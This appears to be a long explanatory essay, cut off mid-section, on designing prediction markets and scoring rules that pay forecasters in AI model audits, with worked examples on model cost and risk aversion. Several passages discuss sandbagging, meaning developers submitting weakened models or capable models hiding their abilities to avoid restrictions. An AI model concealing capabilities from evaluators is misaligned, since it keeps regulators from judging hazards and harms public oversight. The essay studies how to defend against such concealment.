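# Prediction markets for auditing AI models, and whether agents will use or submit their best model

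## What is a prediction market for auditing AI models?

In a prediction market, people bet on a future event, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. In a prediction market for auditing AI models, the event is how a particular model will perform on a test. Whoever wants the audit puts up money to give people who know something about the model a reason to bet. The idea draws on forecasting, where such markets are familiar, and on mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which self-interested parties reveal what they know.

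Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new model, and wants to know whether the model can break into a simulated company network without human help. A laboratory will run the full test in November, with 20 exercises and ten hours for each. In October, the regulator opens betting on whether the model will finish at least 8 of them. Engineers at the company have a fair idea of the answer. An outside security firm that worked with the company's earlier models can make a decent guess, and somebody else may own an AI system that forecasts such results well. The regulator has none of this knowledge and wants to buy it.

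The regulator is the *principal*, the body that wants the information and pays for it. The model under test is the *audited model*, and the question about the 20 exercises is an *audit question*. An *agent* is any participant with a choice of models: the developer, an outside auditor, or an AI system acting for itself.

### From question to payment

The principal first has to write questions that it can later answer without dispute. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, want four things from a contract: anyone can check the outcome, the same measurement will still exist when the contract ends, no trader can push the outcome, and enough people care to trade. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, is stricter about wording and wants every forecast of a disaster to specify the triggering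 condition, severity, deadline, territory and the model's causal role. "Is the model dangerous?" fails these tests. The network question does well except on Fradkin and colleagues' condition that no trader can push the outcome. They wrote mostly about national employment statistics, which no trader is big enough to move. A single model's test score is much easier to move, especially for the developer, who owns the model. An agent who can bet "no" and also make the model fail can profit by doing both.

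Next, each agent reports the probability it believes, either by stating it or, equivalently, by buying and selling shares until the price matches it. The agents can be AI models as well as people. *Prediction Arena* (2026) ran AI models as autonomous traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, two public betting exchanges, and gave one group of them real money. Abaluck estimates that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than people with a proven record.

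Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, came closer to an audit. Three language models forecast whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The forecasters saw the text of each question and a short unbranded description of each model, and after every round of 25 questions they learned which answers had been correct. They were right 79.1% of the time when Todasco only asked for a forecast, and 81.5% when they also had to stake a fictional currency. With nine runs per condition, that difference could well be chance (p = .089). Four of the six models were strong and two were weak, and by the scores Todasco reports, a forecaster who knew which were which could have been right 86% of the time by making the same prediction for a given model on every question. The pilot shows that AI systems can act as forecasters, but it is weak evidence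 that they forecast well.

After the betting closes, the principal runs the test and records the answer, a step called *settlement*. It can test every question or only a few chosen at random. An agent that cannot tell which questions will count still does best to bet on each as if it will, though its expected payment for each is smaller. Settling questions that no affordable test can answer is harder and requires another method. The principal pays agents using a formula it announced at the start.

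The regulator now has a probability before the test. It can use the prices to decide where to spend laboratory time, and for questions it never tests, the price is its only estimate.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay by Chan for the research organisation GovAI, describes nearly the same procedure without money. The regulator takes the evaluations that a developer has submitted and builds new tests in the same category. The developer then predicts yes or no for each one, in a monitored setting where it cannot run the tests. If its predictions are little better than chance, it does not understand its own model, and the regulator can demand more testing or delay the release. The regulator has to stop the developer from running the tests in advance because the aim is to measure understanding. A market can drop that precaution, since a developer who runs the tests in private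 and bets on the results is selling the information that the principal wants.

### Two meanings of "best model"

Whether agents will bring their best model to such a market is really two questions, because there are two models to choose.

The outside security firm chooses a *forecasting model*, the model it uses to predict what the audit will find. It may have a small one that costs almost nothing to run and a large one that costs fifty times as much. It will run the large one if the better forecast earns enough extra to cover the added cost. This choice is a matter of cost and effort, and it doesn't change which model is audited.

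The developer chooses which version of a model to submit for an audit and how fully to let it show its abilities. It may hold back a stronger version, or submit the right version without the tools and prompting that bring out its best work. Submitting the stronger model need not cost more, but a strong result on a hazardous task can lead to restrictions, which gives the developer a reason to conceal what the model can do. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging.

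In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper on contracts with AI agents, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume that capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". They write *t* ⊵ *t̂* when an agent of type *t* can pass every evaluation that an agent of type *t̂* can pass. An agent of type *t* can then pose only as the types in the set *C*(*t*) = {*t̂* : *t* ⊵ *t̂*}. For example, a model able to finish 12 of the network exercises can pose as one that finishes 5, but not the reverse. On this assumption, a high score proves ability, provided the tested model is the declared one, while a low score could come from a weak model or from a capable one hiding its ability.

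A forecast doesn't show whether a costly model produced it, since anyone can type "0.9" without using a model at all. The principal can only make the payment depend on what happens, using a scoring rule.

### Why honest forecasts pay

One agent is asked one yes-or-no question. It privately believes the probability of yes is *p*, and it reports *r*. Paying it $10 × *r* if the answer is yes and $10 × (1 − *r*) if the answer is no rewards exaggeration, although the rule looks fair. An agent that believes 0.6 expects $5.20 from reporting 0.6 and $6.00 from reporting 1.

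A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which the agent expects most from reporting exactly what it believes. Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, gives the two standard examples. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (*x* − *r*)², where *x* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The logarithmic rule, with a scale *b* in dollars, pays *b* ln *r* for a yes and *b* ln(1 − *r*) for a no. Why the truth is the best report under the logarithmic rule takes two lines:

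E(*r*) = *p* · *b* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) · *b* ln(1 − *r*)

E′(*r*) = *b* [*p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)], which is positive below *r* = *p*, zero at *r* = *p* and negative above it.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so under the rule alone the agent can only lose money or break even. The principal can also pay the agent a fixed fee, which does not change the agent's incentive because it does not depend on the report.

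Under this rule, an agent's expected loss from misreporting its belief is small for a slight lie and grows with the size of the lie. With *b* = $10, an agent who believes 0.6 loses about 5 cents in expectation by reporting 0.65, and $3.11 by reporting 0.9. The small loss for a slight lie is a concern for audits because it also means that a slightly better forecast earns only slightly more.

Underestimating a dangerous ability does more harm than overestimating it, and a regulator using a proper rule can account for this in its decisions without changing the payments. For example, it can restrict any model whose probability of passing the hazardous test exceeds 10%. Chan considers penalizing underestimates more heavily, but warns that this invites overestimates. If predictions are yes-or-no and a wrong "no" is penalized nine times as heavily as a wrong "yes", an agent should answer "yes" whenever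 it puts the chance above 10%, so the regulator cannot tell a belief of 15% from one of 95%.

That works for outside agents, who do not care what the regulator decides, but it works badly for the developer, who wants approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies scoring rules combined with an approval threshold and characterises when the conflict between the two makes truthful reporting break down. A developer who believes the probability is 0.3 but reports 0.1 to win approval gives up an expected $1.54 or so at *b* = $10, so it will lie if the release is worth more than that. If the release is worth $10 million, the regulator needs a *b* of about $65 million to make truthful reporting more profitable than lying.

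### The market scoring rule and one trade

Scoring every agent separately also wastes money. In Conitzer's example, two agents hold the same information and a third holds different information. All three receive the same payment, although the second added no information. The *market scoring rule*, which Conitzer credits to the economist Robin Hanson, addresses this by keeping a single public probability that anyone may change. At settlement, an agent who changed the probability receives the score of the new value minus the score of the old one. The agent can't influence the old score, so it faces the same incentives as under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and the two-line argument still applies.

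If the market on the network question uses a logarithmic rule with *b* = $10 and starts at a price of 0.5, a first agent who believes the probability is 0.6 moves the price to 0.6. It gains 10 × ln(0.6/0.5) = $1.82 if the answer is yes and loses 10 × ln(0.5/0.4) = $2.23 if the answer is no, so it expects to gain 0.6 × 1.82 − 0.4 × 2.23 = $0.20. A second agent, who believes the probability is 0.3, then moves the price down. These beliefs and moves match a worked example in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) about a software release date.

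| | If yes | If no | Expected by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, 0.5 to 0.6 | +$1.82 | −$2.23 | +$0.20 |
| Second agent, 0.6 to 0.3 | −$6.93 | +$5.60 | +$1.84 |
| Total paid by the regulator | −$5.11 | +$3.36 | |

The payments in between cancel, so the regulator pays only for the change from the first price to the last. If the answer is no, the last price was more accurate than a coin toss, and the regulator pays $3.36. If the answer is yes, the last price was less accurate than the first, and the agents together owe $5.11. The regulator can lose at most *b* ln 2, or $6.93, on a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5.

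The 20-cent reward for moving a forecast from 50% to 60% is less than the cost of running a 25-cent forecasting model, so an agent using that model would do better not to take part. Multiplying *b* by a thousand raises the reward to $201 and the regulator's greatest possible loss to $6,931.

The price does not always reflect the agents' private information. Suppose the laboratory will use one of two versions of the exercises, and the model can pass only one of them. One agent knows which version the laboratory will use, and another knows which version the model can pass. Together they know whether the model will pass. If every combination is equally likely, each agent alone puts the probability of a pass at 0.5 and leaves the price there. Conitzer, who gives an example of this form, calls it a knife-edge case because if the combinations are not quite equally likely, the first agent makes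 a small trade, from which the second can work out the rest. But then the first agent can deliberately trade the wrong way, wait for the misled second agent to push the price to the wrong extreme, and trade against it at a large profit. The argument that agents should trade honestly under a market scoring rule applies only to an agent that ignores its own later trades.

### Incentive compatibility and willingness to take part

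A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when honest reporting is each agent's best choice. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the agent must assume about the others. In the weak version, which economists call ex-interim, honesty is best on average over what the others might know, provided they are honest. In the ex-post version, honesty is best whatever the others know, again provided they are honest. A strategy-proof mechanism makes honesty best even when the others lie.

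Conitzer put prediction markets into this framework by supposing that agents hand over their information itself and that a formula turns it into a probability. The market then provides the ex-interim guarantee if it pays each agent for what its information adds to earlier reports. To provide the ex-post guarantee, it pays each agent for the difference between the forecast made with its information and the forecast made without it. This second rule is the forecasting counterpart of the Clarke mechanism, a well-known payment scheme for public goods. Conitzer concedes that the strict version is probably impractical, because no formula can process everything a person might know. An AI audit adds the difficulty that a developer's information includes its trade secrets.

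Ghoneim and Williamson prove that honesty under ordinary market scoring rules requires three conditions: agents trade in a fixed order, each trades once and influences the others only through that trade, and no agent expects to lose by taking the others' views into account. They consider these conditions very restrictive, and an open market would be unlikely to meet them. They then construct markets that are strategy-proof without these conditions but have a larger worst-case loss for whoever runs them, and show that no smaller increase in that loss would be enough.

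These theorems apply to a test result as well as to an election. They assume that the agent already has its information and cannot affect the outcome. An outside auditor that runs its cheap forecasting model, gets 0.55 and reports 0.55 is being honest. A developer is also being honest if it decides to submit a weakened model, predicts that the model will fail, and is paid when it does. Under a proper scoring rule, the principal has no grounds to object to either of them, even though the auditor didn't use its best model and the developer didn't submit its best one.

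A mechanism must make agents willing to take part as well as honest. For outside agents, a market scoring rule largely does this already, because an agent who leaves the price alone neither gains nor loses, and one who can improve it expects a gain before costs. Developers have more at stake. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regulatory scheme based on the decision to take part. A provider pays a fee for a licence whose value depends on test evidence. The regulator designs the licences so that only providers who meet the requirement can expect to earn back the fee, and the others choose to stay out. Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist exactly when the set of failing evidence distributions is closed and convex, which means, among other things, that a provider cannot pass by switching at random between two failing models. Their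 experiments concern fairness and reliance on spurious features, where a compliant provider wants to show that it complies. When the audit is for a hazardous ability, the developer of a strong model has a reason to hide what it can do.

### What exists already

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published or run a market that pays agents for using or submitting their best model in an AI audit, though the parts of such a market exist in several places.

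*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest proposed design to such a market, a logarithmic market on which of several language models is better at a given task. Traders report probabilities, submit test questions with answers, or do both, and the collected questions can decide the winner when no outside answer will arrive. The market pays for good questions by reducing its scale, *b*, as they come in. If a trader's submission cuts *b* from $10 to $9 while the price is 0.5, and the trader leaves the price alone, they earn 69 cents whichever model wins. Hossain and colleagues prove that honest probabilities are optimal, that the operator's loss is limited, and that a trader who withholds questions can gain at most a small amount that the designer controls. The last result does not cover concealment by developers, because the competing models are given and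 nobody chooses how well they perform. The paper also assumes that traders already have their evidence, and does not address the effort of getting it.

A market of this kind has operated. Gensyn, the company where two of those authors work, announced Delphi in a press release on 11 December 2025, with a first market on a general reasoning benchmark (Gensyn, 2025). Users bought stakes in listed models while the models were tested on the benchmark. A logarithmic market scoring rule set the prices, and winners received test tokens with no real economic value (Gensyn, *What is Delphi?*). In its launch post, *Introducing Delphi*, Gensyn promised that users would soon be able to enter an open-source model with their own prompt and earn rewards if it won. That would have rewarded people for submitting a strong model, though in a contest where strength could only help them. Gensyn now labels the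 post out of date, and Delphi has become a set of tools for markets on any topic.

Public exchanges offer less. A LessWrong post, *Proposal: Liquid Prediction Markets for AI Forecasting*, counted about 25 AI markets on Polymarket, most of them dull and all thinly traded. In 2026, Fradkin and colleagues still found the questions coarse and suggested that AI companies and other large firms sponsor better ones.

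The useful work on the developer's side studies how to audit self-reports, without any betting. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study a principal who wants every agent to report its own competence truthfully but can re-examine only some of them. Their examples are home exams, earnings and recycling. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the principal chooses how often to audit each kind of report and backs the audits with penalties. That paper assumes the principal knows the distribution of the agents' true types, whereas Meir and colleagues prefer that truthfulness not depend on this knowledge. Their approach has an advantage here, because a regulator facing a new generation of models is unlikely to know the distribution. But the results need reworking before they apply to AI audits, because a student who exaggerates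 an exam mark wants a higher grade, while a developer with a dangerous model wants it to score lower.

Abaluck's proposal is the closest to a working regulatory scheme. An outside body would run a suite of forecasting models with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes, and a high enough forecast probability of disaster would trigger a pause. Ideally, Abaluck would combine this with public prediction markets and internal ones where laboratory staff trade with money their employer gives them. Since the outside body picks the forecasting models, nobody has to be paid to use a good one. The laboratories could still hide information from the forecasters, so Abaluck relies on audits of the records, civil penalties, loss of the authorisation to train or deploy, and criminal liability.

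## When does it pay to use the strongest model, given its cost?

The outside security firm has to choose which forecasting model to run before it can report a probability. Suppose the firm is the only agent, and the regulator pays it by the logarithmic market scoring rule, with every audit question starting at a probability of 0.5. The firm owns two models. The cheap one outputs 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the rest, while the strong one outputs 0.9 or 0.1. Both are calibrated, so the correct answer is yes 60% of the time when the cheap model outputs 0.6, and 90% of the time when the strong one outputs 0.9.

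### Why better information never lowers the expected payment

Write *S*(*r*, 1) for the payment after a yes and *S*(*r*, 0) for the payment after a no. An agent that believes *p* and reports *r* expects *p* · *S*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *p*) · *S*(*r*, 0). For each *r* this is a straight line in *p*, and under a proper rule the honest report always picks the highest line. An honest agent therefore expects

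*G*(*p*) = max over *r* of [*p* · *S*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *p*) · *S*(*r*, 0)].

The highest of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downward. For the logarithmic rule starting at 0.5, the curve is

*G*(*p*) = *b* [*p* ln 2*p* + (1 − *p*) ln 2(1 − *p*)],

which is zero at *p* = 0.5 and climbs to *b* ln 2 at either end.

Now suppose the cheap model forecasts 0.6, the firm also runs the strong model, and the cheap model has no information that the strong one lacks. The strong model will forecast 0.9 with probability 5/8 and 0.1 with probability 3/8, because its possible forecasts have to average to 0.6. On a convex curve, the average height at the two outer points is never below the height at the point between them, so the firm expects to earn at least as much with the strong forecast as without it. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call the difference,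 E[*G*(*X*)] − *G*(E[*X*]), the information gain, where *X* is the agent's forecast after it gets the new information. With *b* = $10, the firm expects to earn $0.20 a question with the cheap model and $3.68 with the strong one.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general version in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when someone who sees only the first source's output could reproduce the second's by adding random noise. The two models here fit this description, because reversing three in eight of the strong model's answers at random produces forecasts exactly as informative as the cheap model's. Choosing a report is a decision problem, so a model that ranks higher in Blackwell's ordering never earns less in expectation under any scoring rule. If both models were free to run, the firm would use the strong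 one.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of models unranked. Suppose model A always answers 0.8 or 0.2, while model B answers 0 or 1, always correctly, on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest. The ordering doesn't rank them because neither model's forecasts can be reproduced from the other's. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* = $10, A earns an average of $1.93 a question and B earns $3.47. If the regulator instead pays $10 for each correct guess of the outcome, A earns $8.00 and B $7.50. So which model is best can depend on the payment rule, and a regulator that wants the firm's best model first has to decide how it will use the forecasts.

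All of this assumes that the agent interprets its model's confidence correctly. If the strong model is right 90% of the time but gives its answers a 99.9% probability, and the firm submits that number unchanged, the firm earns about one cent a question, less than it would with the cheap model. An agent with a record of its model's past accuracy can correct the number before reporting it, but an agent using a new model in a new kind of audit may not know what correction to make.

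### The cost threshold

Let *g* be a model's expected score for each dollar of *b*, and *c* its cost per question. The agent wants the model with the largest *b* · *g* − *c*. It prefers the strong model to the cheap one only if

*b* (*g*_strong − *g*_cheap) > *c*_strong − *c*_cheap,

and it takes part at all only if the better of the two covers its own cost. In the example, *g* is 0.020 for the cheap model and 0.368 for the strong one. With *b* = $10 the strong model is therefore worth up to $3.48 a question in extra running costs. If it costs $5 more, the firm runs the cheap one until *b* exceeds 5/0.348, or about $14.37. At that scale the regulator expects to pay $5.29 for each strong forecast, and could lose $9.96 on a question.

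The gain in expected score also depends on where the improvement falls between 0 and 1. Near 0.5, *G*(*p*) is roughly 2*b*(*p* − 0.5)², so halving the distance from 0.5 cuts the reward to a quarter. At *b* = $10, moving from calibrated forecasts of 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.65 and 0.35 earns 26 cents, while moving from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.95 and 0.05 earns $1.27. A regulator whose questions are hard for every available model will need a much larger *b* to make any effort worthwhile.

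A third model complicates the comparison. Suppose the firm also has a middling model that answers 0.75 or 0.25.

| Forecasts | Cost per question | Net, *b* = $10 | Net, *b* = $15 | Net, *b* = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or 0.40 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | $1.10 | $0.21 | $0.86 | $1.52 |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | $5.10 | −$1.42 | $0.42 | $2.26 |

At *b* = $15, the strong model is more profitable for the firm than the cheap one, but the firm runs the middling one. It switches to the strong model only when *b* passes $16.86. A regulator that sets *b* by comparing the strongest model with the weakest will get a model in between, and may not notice because it sees only the forecasts. For the same reason, it can't reimburse the $5 unless it can check which model the firm ran.

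### Which costs count

Only costs that depend on the choice belong in the comparison. Once the firm has trained the strong model, it has paid the training bill whichever model it runs, so the bill should have no influence on a single question. Before training, it matters a great deal. If training costs *F* and the firm expects to bet on *N* questions, training pays when

*N* [*b* (*g*_strong − *g*_cheap) − (*c*_strong − *c*_cheap)] > *F*.

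With *b* = $20, the strong model nets $1.96 more per question than the cheap one, so a $50,000 training run needs about 25,500 questions to pay for itself. With *b* = $1,000, it needs 146 questions. For an audit of only 20 questions, *b* would have to be about $7,200, and the regulator could lose up to $100,000 across the 20 questions. This is an argument for running many audits under one set of rules, since a model trained for one audit can also earn money in the others to cover its training cost.

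The regulator also has to announce *b* before the firm trains the strong model, and keep to it. Once the strong model exists, a *b* slightly above $14.37 is enough to get the firm to run it instead of the cheap one. A firm that expects the regulator to cut *b* to that level later will not train the strong model.

Exposure is also a cost, because competitors can infer from a long run of unusually accurate forecasts that the firm has a strong model, which it may have wanted to keep secret. If the first few bets cause most of the harm, exposure is like a training cost, which the firm weighs once against everything it expects to earn in the market. If every forecast helps competitors train their own models, exposure is a cost per question and belongs in *c*. Computing time that the firm already owns also belongs in *c*, at the price a customer would have paid for it. These costs can be far larger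 than the cost of electricity, and the regulator would have difficulty estimating them.

### When the principal should want a weaker model

The regulator should pay for a stronger model only when the improvement in its decisions is worth more than the price. Suppose releasing a model that passes the hazardous test would cost the public $9,000, and restricting one that fails it would cost $1,000. (The amounts are kept small to match the example.) The regulator should then restrict whenever the probability of a pass exceeds 10%. At its starting probability of 0.5, it restricts. It would still restrict if the cheap model gave 0.6 or 0.4, or if the strong model gave 0.9. If the strong model gave 0.1, it would be indifferent. Neither model can improve the decision, so the regulator should pay for neither. A still stronger model that gives 0.95 or 0.05 is worth $250 a question, because half the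 time it gives 0.05, and the regulator can then release the audited model at an expected cost of $450 instead of restricting it at an expected cost of $950.

The efficient model is the one worth the most to the principal after subtracting its running cost. The logarithmic rule doesn't generally lead the agent to choose that model, because the curve *G* doesn't depend on the regulator's decision. A rule can lead the agent to choose it by paying the agent whatever its forecast saves the regulator. In this example, a report below 10% earns $1,000 if the model fails the test and loses $9,000 if it passes, and any other report earns nothing. An agent that believes 0.05 expects to earn $500 by reporting it, which is exactly what the regulator expects to save, while an agent that believes 0.3 would expect to lose money by reporting 0.05. Because the agent receives the full benefit of better information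 and bears its full cost, it picks the efficient model without the regulator having to know what any model costs.

One drawback is that the regulator hands over all of the benefit, although it can recover some by charging a fixed fee to take part. Another is that the agent has to be able to pay $9,000 when it is wrong. With realistic stakes for a dangerous model, few outside auditors could cover the loss.

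### Getting more effort from a fixed budget

Most research on paying for costly forecasts assumes that the agent never pays anything and that the principal can spend at most a fixed amount. The principal then can't raise *b* and can choose only the shape of the rule. The results are theorems about idealised forecasters, often motivated by school grading, and applying them to AI audits is an extrapolation.

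Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, study an agent that starts with the same belief as the principal. It can either make an effort, which gives it a signal to update on, or keep that belief. Among proper rules with payments between 0 and a budget *B*, they look for the one that maximises how much more the agent expects to be paid if it makes the effort. When the agent forecasts a single number, such as the probability of a yes, the best rule makes *G* a V with its lowest point at the starting probability. The principal needs to know nothing else about the agent's information.

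For a question that starts at 0.5, this rule pays *B* if the agent names the correct side and nothing otherwise. When the starting probability is 0.2, a report of 0.2 or more earns *B* after a yes, while a lower report earns *B*/4 after a no. An agent that knows nothing new expects 0.2*B* either way, so it gains nothing by always betting on "no". This adjustment matters for questions about hazardous abilities, which usually start at a low probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 half the time and 0 otherwise. Running it raises the agent's expected payment by 0.125*B*. If the regulator instead paid *B* for any correct guess, the agent would guess "no" every time, and running the model would earn it nothing extra.

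For any one report, the payments after yes and after no differ by at most *B*, so the slope of *G* never exceeds *B*, and moving from 0.6 to 0.9 adds at most 0.3*B* to *G*. The budget *B* must therefore be at least $16.67 to make the firm spend $5 more on the strong model. The V-shaped rule needs exactly this much, while the quadratic rule, scaled to pay at most *B*, needs $33.33. Even under the V-shaped rule, protecting the firm from losses nearly triples the regulator's expected payment per forecast in this case, to $15.00 from $5.29 under the logarithmic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the firm loses $23.13 whenever a forecast of 0.9 turns out wrong.

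The V-shaped rule saves money by ignoring fine distinctions, such as whether a report is 0.6 or 0.9. Both earn the same, so the agent has no incentive to misreport which it believes, but also none to report it accurately. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes honesty strictly best. Even with the mixture, an agent already at 0.6 gains almost nothing from a model that would move it to 0.7 or 0.5, because *G* is nearly straight over that range. The quadratic rule pays 0.01*B* for the same information.

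Whether that matters depends on what the principal knows about the agent's models. Chen and Yu assume it knows only a set of possibilities, and they maximise the smallest information gain across the set. They limit the agent's expected payment instead of every actual payment, which allows the logarithmic rule. With one possibility, the best rule is again V-shaped. With a finite list, a linear program finds the best rule, and its curve is made of straight pieces. For an agent that can keep refining its forecast by ever smaller amounts, the quadratic rule gives the strongest incentive among smooth rules if the principal knows only a lower limit on how much each refinement moves the forecast. If the information comes from watching repeated trials with an unknown success rate, the logarithmic rule is best. An auditor does something similar when it runs the audited model on practice exercises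 and counts the passes, so there is some case for making the logarithmic rule the default for audits.

An agent's choice is often more about how long to run a model than which one to run. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, considers a weather forecaster who can always pay for another simulation, and notes that proper scoring rules differ in how much precision they encourage. For audit questions with a numerical answer, such as the time a model needs to finish an exercise, Wu (2024), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, lets the agent choose the precision of its signal at a cost. He gives a necessary and sufficient condition for it to be optimal to pay the whole budget if the estimate is close enough to the truth, and nothing otherwise.

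An audit usually has many questions and one budget, and splitting the budget equally among the questions can waste most of it. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions, each starting at a probability of 0.5, and the strong model has an independent 1-in-20 chance of finding the answer to each. If the regulator splits $100 equally and scores every question separately, running the model is worth $2.50 to the agent. If the agent can instead run the model first and then stake the whole $100 on one question, running it is worth $32.08, because the model finds at least one answer 64% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that scoring questions separately can weaken the incentive by a factor proportional to the number of questions, and that letting the agent choose is always at least one-eighth as good as the optimum.

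An auditor might abuse this freedom by picking a question it already knew the answer to. The V-shaped rule pays little for the expected answer, which discourages questions that are obvious to everyone but not those that are obvious only to the auditor. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies agents that decide separately how hard to work on each task. One family of its rules pays only when enough answers are right, which makes a single lucky question less useful. Another adds up separate scores and keeps the total between zero and the budget, but this can remove the incentive to answer honestly, because an agent close to the ceiling gains nothing from another correct answer.

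### Agents that dislike risk

An agent that dislikes risk may prefer a vague forecast to an accurate one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) illustrates this with a quadratic rule that pays up to 100. An analyst who believes an event has a 0.75 probability and reports 0.75 receives 93.75 if it happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 guarantees 75. A cautious enough analyst will choose the guaranteed payment, so the rule is not proper for that analyst.

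Liu and Saona assume an agent with exponential utility, −e^(−*θz*) for an amount of money *z*, where the principal knows *θ*, the degree of risk aversion. The agent can buy one signal at a fixed cost, and payments lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem says that a rule is proper for this agent exactly when it has the form

*s*(*r*, *x*) = −(1/*θ*) ln[*H*(*r*) + *h*(*r*)(*x* − *r*)],

where *H* is a positive concave function and *h*(*r*) is its slope at *r*, or any of the permitted slopes if it has a kink there. This is the usual description of a proper rule, applied to the agent's utility instead of its money. They then show that the strongest incentive to buy the signal comes from an *H* shaped like an upside-down V with its peak at the starting probability, and that its coefficients depend only on that probability and *θ*.

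Applying their utility function to the logarithmic rule gives an awkward result for the security firm. Its best report satisfies

*r*/(1 − *r*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/(1 + *θb*)),

so when *θb* = 1, a firm that believes 0.9 reports 0.75. Raising *b* to pay for a costlier model makes the firm hedge more. As *b* grows without limit, the certain sum that the firm would accept in place of the strong model's winnings never exceeds the equivalent sum for the cheap model by more than 0.49/*θ*. With *θ* = 0.1 per dollar, that is $4.90, and no *b* will ever persuade the firm to spend the extra $5. Such an agent is very cautious, since it would pay $4.34 to escape an even bet of $10. But the same arithmetic holds with every amount multiplied by a thousand, and a small auditing firm might well be that cautious about $10,000.

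A fixed prize for naming the correct side does much better. When the question starts at 0.5, this rule is optimal for every *θ*, so the regulator can choose the shape of the rule without knowing how cautious the firm is. A risk-neutral firm needs a prize of $16.67 to use the strong model, while the firm with *θ* = 0.1 needs only $13.24. The strong model raises the chance of winning from 60% to 90%, which increases the average payoff and removes much of the uncertainty, and a cautious agent values both. Liu and Saona find the same pattern in an example where a signal raises the chance of winning a prize of 1 from 50% to 75%. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 0.25 for the signal and a moderately risk-averse one up to 0.263, but an extremely risk-averse one would pay almost nothing.

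If the question starts anywhere else, the optimal rule depends on *θ*, which a regulator would have to guess. In their review of earlier work, Liu and Saona describe a way to elicit exact probabilities without knowing *θ*. The principal fixes the prizes, and the report changes only the chance of winning them. This preserves the incentive to report honestly, but the principal still has to work out how large the prize must be to cover the cost of a strong model.

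### Agents with different costs and abilities

Suppose a second firm can run an equally strong model for $3 more than a cheap one, while the first firm's strong model still costs $5 more. At any *b* between $8.62 and $14.37, the second firm uses its strong model and the first uses its cheap one. This is the better outcome if the regulator needs only one good forecast per question. But the regulator has to know the firms' costs to find that range, and each firm has a reason to overstate its own.

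Luo, Shah and colleagues (2016) design payments for this situation in *Parametric Prediction from Parametric Agents*. A principal wants to estimate a number, and each agent privately knows its own cost of precision. The agents first report their costs. The principal then tells each agent how much precision it wants and offers a payment that falls by *K* times the squared error of the agent's estimate, where *K* plays the same role as *b*. In one version, each unit of precision costs the same amount *θ* (unrelated to risk aversion here), which is equally likely to lie anywhere above a known minimum *θ*_min. The factor is then *K* = *θ*/(2*θ* − *θ*_min). An agent with the lowest possible cost gets *K* = 1, so it bears the principal's full loss from error, as in the efficient rule for the regulator's decision. Agents with higher costs bear only part of that loss and supply too little precision.

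For example, suppose costs range from 0.01 to 0.04 and the principal starts with a variance of 1. If the lowest-cost agent available has a cost of 0.04, the principal asks it for 2.8 units of precision, although it would want 4 if it could observe the cost directly. The principal accepts the worse forecast because if it offered generous terms to high-cost agents, low-cost agents would claim high costs to get them. If an agent's cost is high enough, the principal requests zero precision, so even a well-designed payment scheme will sometimes leave unused a strong model that would have been worth running.

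Luo and colleagues also show that the number of agents worth hiring depends on how costs rise with precision. If each unit of precision costs the same as the last, the principal should hire only the cheapest agent. If the cost grows with the square of precision, the principal should hire every agent and ask for more precision from the cheaper ones. AI forecasting is probably closer to the second case. Running the same model a thousand times costs a thousand times as much but repeats the model's systematic mistakes, so each further unit of precision costs more. However, Luo and colleagues assume that agents make independent errors and don't collude. Auditors whose forecasting models are built on the same language model would make many of the same errors, so hiring all of them would add less than the theorem implies.

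The principal can also offer a menu of payment rules and let each agent choose the one that suits its cost. Li and colleagues cite later work in which such a menu, made up entirely of V-shaped rules, helps when costs are private. It is less clear how much it helps. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, considered a forecaster of unknown expertise who can refine an estimate at a constant cost per unit of precision, when the principal can verify neither the cost nor the precision. He found that contracts that let forecasters sort themselves by expertise tend to be much less valuable than contracts that make them compete.

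## How does a shared market price change the choice of model?

So far the security firm has been the only agent, and its forecast has always moved the price from 0.5. In an open market, other agents may trade first, and a market scoring rule pays only for improvement on the current price. The firm's gain from running its strong model then depends on which models the others ran and who traded first.

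### What a forecast earns after somebody else's

Under the logarithmic rule, an agent that believes *p* and finds the price at *q* expects to earn

*b* [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

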